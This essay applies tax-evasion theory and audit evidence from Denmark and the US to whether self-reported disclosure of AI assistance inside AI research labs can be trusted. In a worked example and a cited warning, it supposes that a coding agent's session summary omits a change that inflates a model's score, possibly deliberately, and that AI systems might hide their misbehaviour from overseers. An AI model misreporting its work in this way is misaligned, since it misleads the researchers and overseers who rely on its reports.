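# Will self-reported disclosure of AI assistance hold up inside AI research pipelines?

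## What counts as disclosing AI assistance?

Disclosure of AI assistance means telling someone what part an AI system played in a piece of work. A biologist does it when she tells a journal that a chatbot drafted her introduction. A programmer does it by marking a contribution to a shared code project as machine-written, and an AI company does it by publishing an estimate of how much of its own research its models carry out. Whoever asks for the disclosure usually cannot see how the work was done and has to take the reporter's word. Tax offices have long had the same problem, and economists have measured when taxpayers report truthfully, so taxation is a useful guide to what AI disclosure rules can achieve.

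The stakes are probably highest in AI research, because errors from undisclosed AI assistance can end up in the next AI system. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The paper found that the leading companies already used their best models to help build better ones, often before the public had access to those models.

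### The steps of building a frontier model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. There is no agreed description of this work. One detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), is named after a database of American occupations and divides the work into more than sixty tasks. Broadly, researchers start with an idea and end with a write-up, and they repeat this process many times before a model is released.

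AI seems to play its smallest part in coming up with research ideas, such as a different mix of training text or a new way of rewarding good answers, and in deciding which ones deserve time on the company's chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps from a single request. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. That measure probably understates AI's influence, since a decision takes far fewer words than a program. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts.

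The researcher then tests the idea, often by comparing a small, inexpensive version of the change with an unchanged model. The researcher picks what to compare, what to measure and which data to use, and models now produce some of that data. One lab employee told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks for training future models. He could not have made nearly as many by himself.

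The change is easiest to see in code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering and research, and classes writing code as part of engineering. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from a share in the low single digits before February 2025.

Someone has to monitor the main training run, which occupies a large cluster of chips, and intervene when something goes wrong. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that data on AI's usefulness for this was limited. By November, OpenAI had estimated that agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves a finished model to its users, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents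 can evidently write most of a company's code and still fail at particular kinds of it.

During and after training, labs run many tests of what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. People cannot grade answers by hand at the volume labs need, so labs have another model do it, a technique called LLM-as-a-judge (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). Toner and colleagues describe its use at massive scale to grade solutions, to filter training data, and in safety training. One AI system may therefore grade a test that another wrote.

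The last stage is the write-up, which may be a paper, an internal memo or a system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already draw charts and look for patterns across experiments. AI systems also draft prose for researchers.

The amount of this work makes it hard to disclose. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median use of coding agents in research grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day. Nobody running agents on that scale can say from memory what each one did.

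### One script and four kinds of evidence

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a new model repairs broken programs. She asks a coding agent to write an evaluation script that gives the model 200 broken programs, runs each repaired version and counts the successes. The agent writes 450 of the script's 500 lines. She writes the other 50, which define a success, and skims the agent's lines. One of the lines she skims drops any program that takes more than a minute to run, which removes some of the hardest cases and raises the model's score.

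A researcher's memo on her results ends with the words "AI tools assisted with the code". This is a self-report, meaning a statement about one's own conduct that no independent record confirms. The statement is true, but a reader wouldn't know from it that an AI agent wrote nine-tenths of the code.

Meanwhile, the agent's software has kept a log with the model's name and version, the time, her instructions and every line the agent inserted. A provenance record is a log or tag like this one, made by the tool itself, that shows which AI system did what and when. It would identify the 450 lines exactly. Chan and colleagues see such logs as an advantage of AI labour because they make an agent's work easier to audit than the equivalent human work, and because agents can be monitored continuously where people would not tolerate it. But logs can be incomplete. If she had pasted the code into her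 editor from a chat window, the editor would have recorded her as the author. OpenAI concedes that its own counts cover most agent use but not all, since the tools change so quickly. A log of the agent's actions also contains little evidence of how carefully she read the result.

A third-party report is a record of the same fact from someone other than the person reporting it, such as the wage statement an employer sends to the tax office. If an outside company supplied the coding agent and sent the researcher's lab a statement of what her account had generated for the project, the lab could compare it with her memo and see how much generated code the word "assisted" covered. The lab would not learn how many of those lines remained in the final script.

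An audit is a later check of reports against evidence, covering some or all of the people who report. Three weeks later, for example, a colleague might compare the log with the memo and read the script line by line. This is the only one of these checks likely to find the dropped programs, and it takes somebody a day.

### Who reports, and to whom

A provenance record becomes a third-party report only if the reader gets it from someone other than the reporter, and that depends on who is reporting.

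A researcher may disclose AI assistance to a journal or to her employer. If she works at the lab that built the agent, the lab has the agent's logs and can check her disclosure against them at any time. A journal that asks for a declaration of AI use usually has no such logs.

The lab reports to the public, or to a regulator where a law requires it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, is an example. It covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Claude leads 26% of that research, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The lab, which is now the party reporting, holds the log that served as a check on the researcher. It also chooses which totals to publish, and outsiders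 have little to compare them with. Anthropic plans to fill that gap by having embedded evaluators monitor figures like these. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's.

At the end of a session, the AI agent summarizes its work for the user, and a busy user reads the summary instead of the code. If the summary of the script omits the one-minute limit, the researcher's memo will too, without any dishonesty on her part. The agent may have left it out deliberately. Chan and colleagues warn that attempts by AI systems to hide misbehaviour could make it hard to tell whether safety is really improving.

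A single published percentage may depend on many self-reports, some of them from machines. OpenAI's success rates for January to July 2026 came from an AI agent that classified sessions as successes or failures when it could determine the task's outcome. Other company figures come from staff surveys.

### Why people want to know

The most obvious reason to disclose AI assistance is reliability. Chan and colleagues think AI systems could turn out to be more or less error-prone than people, and that humans may find AI's errors harder to notice. A colleague who knows which 450 lines the agent wrote, and that nobody read them closely, can check those lines for errors first.

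Assigning credit and responsibility requires information that a line count doesn't provide. A promotion committee wants to know who thought of the evaluation and who decided what counted as success. If the score later proves wrong, a person who had the chance to catch the mistake will have to answer for it.

People also have to oversee the AI's work while it happens. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen this gap by producing more code and more decisions for people to review, and by giving a company a motive to employ fewer reviewers. A manager who doesn't know where agents are acting cannot tell how wide the gap is.

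The last reason concerns the world outside the lab. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, might greatly speed up progress, since each improved model could help make the next. The workshop participants disagreed about how likely that was. Toner and colleagues nevertheless warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting products began to operate outside. OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track AI's progress in building better AI. Totals would be enough for this tracking, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect the more sensitive totals confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide aggregates.

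Comparing an AI tool to a compiler is fair when the tool finishes a line of code as the programmer types, but the comparison fits the 450 lines badly. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI tools as a mundane extension of existing software, comparable to writing in a modern programming language instead of machine code. Those observers would see little here to disclose, since nobody adds a note to a paper to say that a compiler translated the program. But compiler bugs are rare, as Chan and colleagues point out, and a compiler doesn't decide which test cases to leave out.

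### Four tests for whether disclosure holds up

Disclosure holds up if it is complete, accurate, and comparable across reporters, and if it stays that way when telling the truth puts the reporter at a disadvantage.

A disclosure is complete if it includes all the AI use it should cover. A lab that counted its coding agents exactly but left out the models that grade its evaluations would have an incomplete disclosure. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that public information about AI research automation depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and that the first transparency laws did not focus on this automation.

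People who answer in good faith can still be poor judges of how much an AI system helped them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI research, which relied on a survey about model use. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

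The labs do not yet measure AI assistance in a common unit, so their figures can't be compared directly. A share of merged code, a ratio of agent days to human days and a success rate on four-hour tasks are all informative, but none can be converted into another. Epoch AI offers a six-level scale of automation as a start on a common vocabulary. At level 0 (AL0), AI adds nothing. At AL1 it is an occasional convenience, and at AL2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At AL3 it does large chunks under close direction and the person combines them. At AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At AL5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

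Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and two honest labs could rate the same month of work a full level apart. In the evaluation script example, the researcher got nine-tenths of a working program from one request, which sounds like AL4, but she also wrote the part that defines success, which sounds like AL3. Such borderline cases are likely to be common, since OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention.

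The fourth test is how much a person or company loses by reporting AI use truthfully. A researcher might lose a referee's good opinion. Labs may well have an incentive to report heavy use at present, because a high figure advertises their product. Toner and colleagues thought it worth recording that private conversations had confirmed the heavy use of AI tools inside the companies as real, "not merely marketing hype". This incentive could change quickly. Chan and colleagues think policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research and where to set regulatory thresholds as automation advances. Under such a rule, a lab just above the line would have a reason to call its AL4 work AL3. The figures labs publish today, when they lose little by being truthful, are therefore weak evidence of what they would report then.

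## What does tax theory predict about self-reports?

The standard economic model of tax evasion grew out of a general theory of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. Becker counted tax evasion and traffic violations as crimes, along with robbery. In this account, offenders differ from law-abiding people in what they stand to gain and lose, and need not have unusual motives.

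The probability of conviction and the size of the punishment matter most to a potential offender. If he is indifferent to risk, only their product counts, so a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters him as well as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine. The first policy is cheaper because it needs fewer police and courts. Becker drew the odd conclusion that the state would do best against such offenders by catching almost none of them and punishing those few enormously. He also saw a possible obstacle in that judges and juries might be unwilling to convict. Anyone drafting a rule on AI disclosure faces the same temptation, since threatening a severe penalty takes much less work than checking.

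### Evasion as a gamble

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax in 1972. Sandmo looks back on their model in *An Evasive Topic*, where he compares the taxpayer to an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one. Reported income is the safe asset because she knows what tax she will pay on it. Unreported income is the risky one because she will pay nothing on it if nobody notices, but a penalty rate above the normal tax rate if somebody does.

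A taxpayer gains by hiding at least a little income whenever the tax rate is higher than the penalty rate multiplied by the probability of detection. Suppose the tax rate is 30% and the penalty rate, charged instead of the tax on detected income, is 60%. Hiding $1,000 saves her $300 if she isn't caught and costs her an extra $300 if she is, so she gains on average when the chance of detection is below one half. Her dislike of risk affects how much she hides, but not whether she hides anything.

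Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10%. At those rates, the model taken literally implies that nearly everyone cheats, and critics have used this against it. Sandmo replies that people act on their perceived chance of being caught, which some data suggest is much higher than the audit rate. He adds that in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who understates her pay is virtually certain to be caught.

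The second answer depends on the difference between an audit and detection. Detection probability is the chance that somebody discovers a false or missing report. It can be close to 100% for an employee even if no inspector visits her, because a computer compares her return with what her employer reported. It can be close to zero for a trader who deals in cash, even during an audit.

### How much to hide

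The chance of detection may also depend on how much the taxpayer hides. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, built this into a version of the model that leaves out risk aversion. If the taxpayer's best choice is to hide part of her income, her report satisfies

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1

Here p is the probability of detection at the income she reports. The penalty, θ, is a fraction of the evaded tax, added to the tax itself, so θ = 1 means she pays what she owed and the same amount again. The elasticity, ε, measures how quickly p rises as she hides more income. If hiding 1% more raises p by 2% of its current value, ε is 2.

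The formula comes from asking whether the taxpayer should hide one more dollar. Hiding it saves her the tax on that dollar. But with probability p she is caught and pays the tax plus a penalty, so the expected cost is p(1 + θ) times the tax. Hiding the extra dollar also makes her more likely to be caught for all the dollars she has already hidden, which multiplies the expected cost by (1 + ε). She stops when the expected cost equals the saving. The tax rate appears on both sides and cancels out.

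When the penalty equals the evaded tax and the elasticity is zero, she should hide everything as long as p is below 50%, but if the elasticity is 4, she should stop hiding more once p reaches 10%. A taxpayer who faces a 10% chance of detection and still reports most of her income may therefore be acting in her own interest. Kleven and colleagues argue that critics overlooked this when they took low audit rates and fines as proof that people comply more than self-interest would suggest. Even with no penalty, she can be better off hiding only some income, because hiding less lowers the chance that she will have to pay the tax on it.

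### What a second report changes

Suppose a consultant earns $90,000 in wages and $10,000 from private clients. Her employer reports her wages to the tax office, but nobody reports her client income. If she reports a total of $80,000, the tax office will catch her through a routine comparison with her employer's statement. If she reports $91,000, the tax office has no document showing that she earned more, and it has few resources for investigating people without a lead.

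Her detection probability is thus near 100% for any report below $90,000 and drops steeply just above it. The model predicts that she will report slightly more than $90,000. At that point p is low, but ε is very high, because hiding a little more would put her back in the range where the wage statement can be used to catch her. A return can therefore be almost honest even when the chance of detection is very low.

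Kleven and colleagues predict from this that total evasion should be low where third parties report most income, since little is left to hide, but that evasion of self-reported income should be high. Stricter enforcement should have a small effect on total evasion and a noticeable one on evasion of self-reported income. Their Danish audits fit the pattern. The misreporting rate (the share of income that people should have reported but left out or misstated) was 0.3% for income reported by third parties and 37% for other income.

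A real tax return has many lines, and the chance that a false entry is detected differs from line to line. The same reasoning implies that people declare the items most likely to be discovered and omit those where the risk is low enough to make lying worthwhile. Researchers would likewise disclose the AI use that an outsider's records would reveal and be less forthcoming about the rest.

### Why a large firm struggles to keep a shared lie

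This assumes that the consultant and her employer do not collude. If the employer agreed to report wages of $50,000 and they split the tax saved, the two documents would match. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, tried to explain why such deals do not ruin the tax system. They first proved that a firm whose employees can all commit to keeping silent would report no wages and pay no tax.

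Real employees cannot bind themselves like this. One may quarrel with the boss, a new recruit may have moral objections, or somebody may accidentally show an inspector the wrong set of books. If each employee has a chance q of revealing the truth, the chance that at least one of N employees does so is 1 − (1 − q)^N. When q is 1%, that chance is about 10% for a firm of ten and 63% for a firm of a hundred. If the penalty equals the evaded tax, evasion stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 50%, which happens at 69 employees.

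An insider who reports a business also needs proof, so having many employees is not enough on its own. A large business needs accurate payrolls and accounts to operate, and many of its staff use them. An insider can help the government find those records and confirm the claim. A family business that buys and sells in cash may have no such records.

Governments can strengthen the effect by paying informers. If the reward is a share of the money recovered, the lie is no longer safe once the number of people who know exceeds one divided by that share. The United States pays 15–30% in large cases, and at 15% the lie would be unsafe once seven employees knew. In real workplaces the number needed is surely higher. The paper acknowledges that informers may lose their jobs or fall out with their colleagues, which raises the number.

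The argument is weakest where few people know about the evasion. When each employee knows only about her own wages, the firm can still safely hide the pay of a small group at the top. That pay is a trivial share of a large firm's wage bill, but hidden profits can be substantial. Kleven and colleagues give the example of illegal tax shelters, which may save a company a lot of money while only a few key accountants understand them. A firm that intends to cheat therefore has good reason to limit who sees its books.

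AI labs resemble the large firm in some ways and the tax shelter in others. Suppose a lab told a regulator that agents wrote a tenth of its code when its programmers could see them writing most of it. Hundreds of people would have to stay quiet, and if any of them spoke up, the code records would prove the claim false. But a small team may calculate the lab's headline percentage, and perhaps only that team knows which sessions it left out. If the lab had invented the measure, an employee who suspected the figure would also have trouble proving it false.

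Honest disclosure is hardest to get from an author who works alone with a chatbot. In the firm model, no scheme of rewards and penalties can make a person report honestly if only that person knows the truth and the government can investigate successfully only after a tip.

### Conscience and social norms

Many economists think calculation explains too little of high tax compliance. They attribute it to social norms, guilt, patriotism and "tax morale", the willingness to pay tax because it seems right. This objection is serious because most people do not appear to look for offences they could commit undetected.

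Sandmo shows that the gambling model can accommodate such feelings. One version adds a stigma that the taxpayer suffers only if the fraud is discovered. Another adds a bad conscience, which she suffers whether or not anyone finds out, so she stays honest unless the expected gain is large enough to outweigh it. Both additions help explain why many people never cheat. The model still predicts that those who do cheat will hide less when detection becomes more likely or penalties rise.

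The title of the Danish paper contains a reply to the morale view: most taxpayers are unable to cheat, rather than unwilling. The gap in honesty between wages and earnings that nobody else reports is good evidence for this, because the same population, with the same schooling and attitudes to the state, reports both. If morale were the main reason for honesty, it would have to be much stronger for wages than for the other earnings.

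Morale may still matter despite this gap. Auditors found nothing wrong with well over half of the self-reported income, even though people had a fair chance of hiding it undetected. Some of that apparent honesty is evasion the auditors missed. The rest could come from conscience or from an exaggerated fear of audits, and we cannot separate these by comparing two misreporting rates.

Conscience will probably do less to encourage AI disclosure than it does to encourage tax compliance, at least for now. Almost everyone knows that hiding income is wrong, but there is less agreement that it is wrong to hide a chatbot's help in tidying up a paragraph. An author who thinks of the chatbot as a spell-checker will feel no guilt about not disclosing it. Stigma may even discourage disclosure, because declaring AI use may lower a referee's opinion of an author's work, whereas declaring income does not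 embarrass a taxpayer.

### The model applied to AI disclosure

The disclosure cost, meaning the loss that comes from reporting AI use truthfully, takes the place of tax. The other terms have counterparts too.

| Tax model | Researcher reporting to a journal | Lab reporting to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| True income | All the AI use that the journal's rule covers | All the AI work in building and testing a model |
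| Reported income | The declaration in the paper | The figures and descriptions the lab submits |
| Tax saved by hiding income | Disclosure cost avoided, such as a referee's doubts | Disclosure cost avoided, such as closer scrutiny |
| Detection probability (p) | Chance that an editor, reader or co-author discovers the omission | Chance that an evaluator or employee exposes it |
| Penalty (θ) | Further loss on discovery, such as a retraction | Further loss on discovery, such as a fine |
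| Elasticity (ε) | How quickly discovery becomes likelier as she omits more | How quickly discovery becomes likelier as the lab omits more |
| Income a third party reports | AI use that a tool's supplier reports to the journal | AI use that an outside assessor records and reports |
| Income only the taxpayer knows | Text from a private chat, or an idea the chatbot suggested | Everything in logs that only the lab can see |

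The bottom right-hand entry is the most worrying. Under the theory, a lab's report is like a plumber's cash income if nobody outside the lab receives its logs, however good those logs are.

In this example with invented numbers, an author who used AI has a 40% chance of getting her paper accepted if she doesn't disclose it and nobody finds out. Disclosing lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, to 35%. If she stays silent and the journal discovers her AI use, the chance falls by 25 points, to 15%.

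Her expected loss from silence is 25 points multiplied by the probability of detection. This is less than the 5 points she would lose by disclosing if the probability of detection is below 20%. In the notation of the tax model, the 25 points are the 5 she tried to save plus a penalty of 20, so θ is 4 and the threshold is 1/(1 + θ), or 20%. If guilt about staying silent bothered her as much as losing 2 points, the threshold would fall to 12%.

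Suppose the journal checks one paper in ten and each check finds half of the undisclosed use. The chance of detection is then 5%, and she loses an average of only 1.25 points by staying silent. To make disclosure the better choice through punishment alone, the journal would have to take 100 points from an author who has only 40. It would need penalties beyond the paper, such as a ban on future submissions.

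A journal has an easier remedy, which is to persuade its referees to think no worse of papers with AI declarations. If this reduced the loss from disclosure from 5 points to 1, authors would do better to disclose at any detection rate above 4%, so the journal's existing checks would be enough. A tax office cannot do the same because the government needs the revenue, but a journal does not need papers to lose points for disclosing AI use.

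The author can also disclose part of what she did, for example by admitting that a chatbot polished her prose but not that it drafted the discussion. Suppose her loss from disclosure rises in proportion to what she admits, the penalty rises in proportion to what she hides, and hiding twice as much makes detection twice as likely. Then the elasticity ε is 1, and she stops hiding more once the chance of detection reaches 10% rather than 20%. The theory therefore predicts many declarations that are true but incomplete.

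### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

That last calculation depends on the phrase "twice as much", which has a clear meaning for income but hardly any for AI assistance. Tax offices measure income in money, but AI use as a whole has no similar unit, so nobody can calculate a misreporting rate for it. A rate can be calculated for something narrow, such as lines of merged code. An author accused of understating her AI use can also reply that she used a different measure, and she may be right.

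A tax office that finds hidden income collects the tax owed, which helps pay for the audit and any informer's reward. A journal that finds undisclosed AI use has used an editor's time and has no money to collect, so it will probably check less than a tax office would, even where the harm is greater. It also cannot know how large a penalty it needs to deter concealment, because how much authors lose by disclosing depends on what referees and colleagues think of AI use that year.

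In the tax model, nobody gains by reporting too much income, so enforcement can concentrate on unreported income. But a lab may exaggerate its AI use to advertise its products. One undeclared AI-written program is enough to refute a lab's claim that it used no AI, while an inspector who doubts that agents wrote 80% of the code needs a reliable count of all of it. Employees who each see a small part of the work could therefore expose a false denial much more easily than an exaggeration.

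Honest mistakes are harder to tell from deliberate omissions in AI disclosure than in tax, which is the most awkward difference between the two. Kleven and colleagues report that even in tax, Danish fines for under-reporting are rare because examiners find it hard to distinguish error from fraud. A taxpayer usually knows roughly what she earned, but a researcher who relied on an agent's summary may not know what she failed to disclose.

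Leniency weakens the incentive to disclose, though. Suppose the journal in the example treats every omission as an oversight and only asks the author to add the missing declaration. If she then loses the same 5 points she would have lost by disclosing at the start, θ is zero, and she does better by staying silent unless detection is certain. Punishing every omission would remove that advantage, but it would also penalize people who forgot or never knew. Authors might well protect themselves with a blanket statement that AI "may have been used" throughout, which would give readers almost no information.

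Danish tax authorities have two partial remedies for the difficulty of telling deliberate under-reporting from mistakes. Examiners raise the penalty when somebody under-reports the same item repeatedly, because a repeated mistake looks less like an accident. The tax office also sends people a return already filled in with information from third parties, so they can't forget to report their wages. A coding tool could do something similar by drafting the declaration from its own log. An author who deleted an entry from that draft would find it much harder to call the omission a mistake.

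## What did tax audits and experiments find?

Ordinary audits are a poor guide to taxpayers' honesty, because inspectors choose returns that look suspicious. To learn about all taxpayers, a tax office has to audit people at random. Denmark's tax office did this in 2007, then tested whether audits and warnings changed what the same people reported. Kleven and colleagues' misreporting rates of 0.3% and 37% come from this experiment.

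### The Danish experiment

The sample of about 42,800 had 17,764 self-employed people and 25,020 "employees", a category that included pensioners and the unemployed. The tax office randomly assigned half the sample to a full audit of the returns they filed in 2007. Taxpayers didn't know this when they filed, and inspectors didn't tell them afterwards that they were in a study. The other half got no audit, even if something in a return would normally have triggered one. The full audits covered every item on a return and used 21% of Denmark's audit resources for the year. The usual audit rate was 4.2%, and those audits varied in depth.

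For each line of a return, the researchers compared what third parties had reported, what the taxpayer had declared and what the inspector thought was correct. Suppose an employer reported paying a woman 400,000 kroner, she declared 380,000, and the inspector found that she had earned 430,000. The 20,000 kroner that her employer reported but she did not declare would count as misreported third-party income, and the 30,000 that neither of them reported would count as misreported self-reported income.

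Inspectors found misreporting equal to about 1.8% of net income overall. Self-reported income made up only 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of the evasion they detected.

The 37% figure may exaggerate evasion, as Kleven and colleagues acknowledge, because it is a share of net income, after deductions and losses. If a man has 100,000 kroner in fees and 80,000 in deductions, none of which anyone else reports, and he hides 8,000 kroner of the fees, he has misreported 8% of his fees but 40% of his net income. When only positive items such as fees and dividends are counted, the misreporting rate is still much higher for self-reported income (15.8%) than for third-party reported income (0.2%). When *Econometrica* published the study in 2011, the abstract left out the percentages and described the two rates as "substantial" and "close to zero", which is safer to rely on than the 37%.

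People were chosen for audit at random, but third-party reporting of their income was not random. People who dislike rules may prefer to work for themselves, which could explain some of the gap. The best evidence against this compares two kinds of income within the same group, self-employed people whose clients reported some of their income to the tax office. They misreported 0.9% of that income and 11.6% of the rest of their self-employment income.

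Personal background explained little about who had errors on their tax returns. The presence and size of self-reported income, together with the tax office's warning flags, accounted for about 17% of the variation, while sex, age, marriage, church membership, home ownership and similar traits accounted for about 2%. Women and church members had somewhat fewer errors, so conscience or social norms may play some part. People who worked in firms with fewer than ten employees had more errors, as one would expect if small firms find it easier to collude with their staff.

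Employers also withhold tax from wages, which might explain honesty about wages better than third-party reporting does. Danish taxpayers misreported 0.2% of third-party reported income when the payer withheld tax and 2.1% when it did not. Withholding may help, but taxpayers were still mostly honest without it. AI disclosure has no obvious equivalent of withholding, so 2.1% is the more relevant figure.

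The audits also suggest a way to separate mistakes from lies, at least across a large group, because honest mistakes should fall in both directions. Inspectors found some people who had reported too much, but the amounts were small compared with the under-reporting. A journal could look for the same imbalance in authors' declarations. If they understated AI use far more often than they overstated it, carelessness alone would be a poor explanation, though an author who trusted an agent's incomplete summary would also understate it.

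### After an audit or a warning letter

A year after the audits, reported income had risen by 2,554 kroner (roughly $500) more per person in the half of the sample assigned to an audit than in the other half. This was 45% of what the inspectors had found on the audited group's returns the year before. About nine-tenths of the extra rise was in self-reported income. Income reported by third parties barely changed, presumably because people already knew they couldn't hide it.

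An audit may not have this effect if it teaches the taxpayer that inspectors are easy to fool. But Danish inspectors contacted people only if they expected to find something, so most people who knew about their audit had seen it succeed. A journal or regulator that carried out weak checks in public might get the opposite result.

In spring 2008, about a month before the filing deadline, the tax office sent letters to a randomly chosen two-thirds of the employees in both halves of the sample. It told half the recipients that it would certainly audit their next return, and the other half that it would audit half the people in their group. It left out the self-employed, who could hide the most income, because including them was administratively impractical.

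Danes receive a pre-filled tax return, which they can change. Among those who got no letter warning of an audit, 13.4% made a change that affected their net income. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, almost entirely because more people adjusted their income upwards. The letter that promised a certain audit had about twice the effect of the one that gave a 50% chance. The letters had less effect on people audited the year before, probably because they already expected scrutiny.

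An increase of 1.65 points is small for a letter that promised a certain audit. Most employees had little self-reported income to correct, and those who did may have guessed that an inspector would struggle to find it. The researchers could measure only how many people changed their returns, because the amounts varied too much to give a clear result. Still, the letters show the limits of raising the audit rate alone. A journal that promised to check every paper would probably get few extra declarations if authors thought its checks rarely found anything. Some of the Danes complained about being singled out, and Kleven and colleagues presume that these people were honest, since cheats would avoid drawing attention to themselves.

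The experiment also tested whether higher tax rates lead to more cheating. Danes paid 49% on income just below 318,700 kroner and 62% on income above it. Almost five times as many self-employed people reported incomes right around that threshold as in neighbouring bands of the same width. If this cluster had come only from cheating that inspectors could detect, it would have disappeared when they corrected the returns. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the response to the higher rate remained, so most of it was legal tax planning or evasion that the inspectors missed.

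What authors lose by disclosing AI assistance corresponds to the tax rate. A journal can reduce that loss without changing the penalty for concealment, whereas a lower tax rate also shrinks any penalty set as a share of the evaded tax. The tax finding therefore need not discourage a journal that wants to make honesty easier.

### The American figures

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) groups income by how much of it third parties report. According to its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023), Americans misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. They misreport 6% of income that third parties report without withholding, and 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting, such as the earnings of many sole proprietors.

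The 55% and the Danish figures were calculated differently, so they don't show that Americans cheat more than Danes. The IRS adds an estimate of the evasion its auditors missed, whereas the Danish figures include only what inspectors found. Kleven and colleagues explain that the IRS used to multiply detected evasion by 3.28, a factor based on a 1976 survey. Official under-reporting for 1992 was 13.2% of the tax due, but without the multiplier it would have been around 4%, compared with 2.4% in the Danish audits. The IRS now uses a different statistical method. It also counts losses as positive amounts when it adds up the income people should have reported, so losses can't shrink the total and inflate the rate, as they may have done in Denmark.

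The American rates rest on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS (2024) announced in October that taxpayers had paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time, and that this share was holding steady. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) shows that the agency had largely assumed this stability. It applied the 2014 to 2016 misreporting rates to the incomes people reported for 2022, so it could not have detected a change in taxpayers' honesty.

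An update to the IRS's tax gap estimates was due in autumn 2025. Johnson, a former IRS research official, reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS's chief executive questioned how useful the estimates were and began a review of the data and methods. Johnson thinks the review may be justified but should not delay publication, because the figures are needed as a baseline for judging recent staffing changes and tax laws. Bell (2026) wrote about the delay in September 2026 in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, and in mid-November EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* still gave the 2022 figure as the most recent. A ten-year-old misreporting rate is tolerable for wages, where the reporting system has changed little, but it would be nearly useless for AI use, which can change several-fold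 within a year.

### Why coverage matters

Coverage is the share of income that third parties report. If c stands for coverage, the Danish rates give

overall misreporting = c × 0.3% + (1 − c) × 37%

At 95% coverage, roughly Denmark's level, this comes to 2.1%, a little above the 1.8% that inspectors found. If third parties reported only 5% of income and the two rates stayed the same, people would misreport about 35% overall. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the rates for positive income items, which avoid the problem with deductions.

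| Income that third parties report | Overall misreporting, using 0.3% and 37% | Overall misreporting, using 0.2% and 15.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 19% | 8% |
| 5% | 35% | 15% |

If a tax office with 5% coverage ran an exceptionally successful campaign that halved misreporting on self-reported income, overall misreporting would only fall from 35% to about 18%. Raising coverage to 95% instead would bring it down to about 2%, even if people were no more honest about the income that only they know.

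This arithmetic illustrates why coverage matters, but it is not a forecast of how much AI use people will hide, because nobody has measured the corresponding rates for AI disclosure. Even in taxation, the rates would probably change with coverage. A country where third parties reported almost nothing would have different inspectors and habits, and taxpayers might respond to new coverage by cheating elsewhere.

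### Paper trails

Several studies have examined transactions that leave a record with someone other than the taxpayer. In *No Taxation without Information* (2015), Dina Pomeranz studied value-added tax in Chile. A firm charges this tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases. Business customers therefore want receipts, which are also evidence of the seller's income. Shoppers can't subtract the tax, so they have little reason to ask for a receipt.

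Pomeranz ran two randomized experiments among more than 400,000 Chilean firms. Warnings of extra monitoring had less effect on reported sales between firms than on reported sales to shoppers, probably because receipts already deterred firms from misreporting what they sold to each other. When a firm expected an audit, its suppliers also paid more tax as a result.

The Brazilian state of São Paulo encouraged shoppers to ask for receipts by offering them rebates and lottery tickets, and let them check online whether a shop had reported their purchase. In *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019), Joana Naritomi found that the programme raised firms' reported sales by at least 21% over four years. Firms also claimed more expenses, but tax revenue still rose by 9.3% after subtracting the cost of the rewards.

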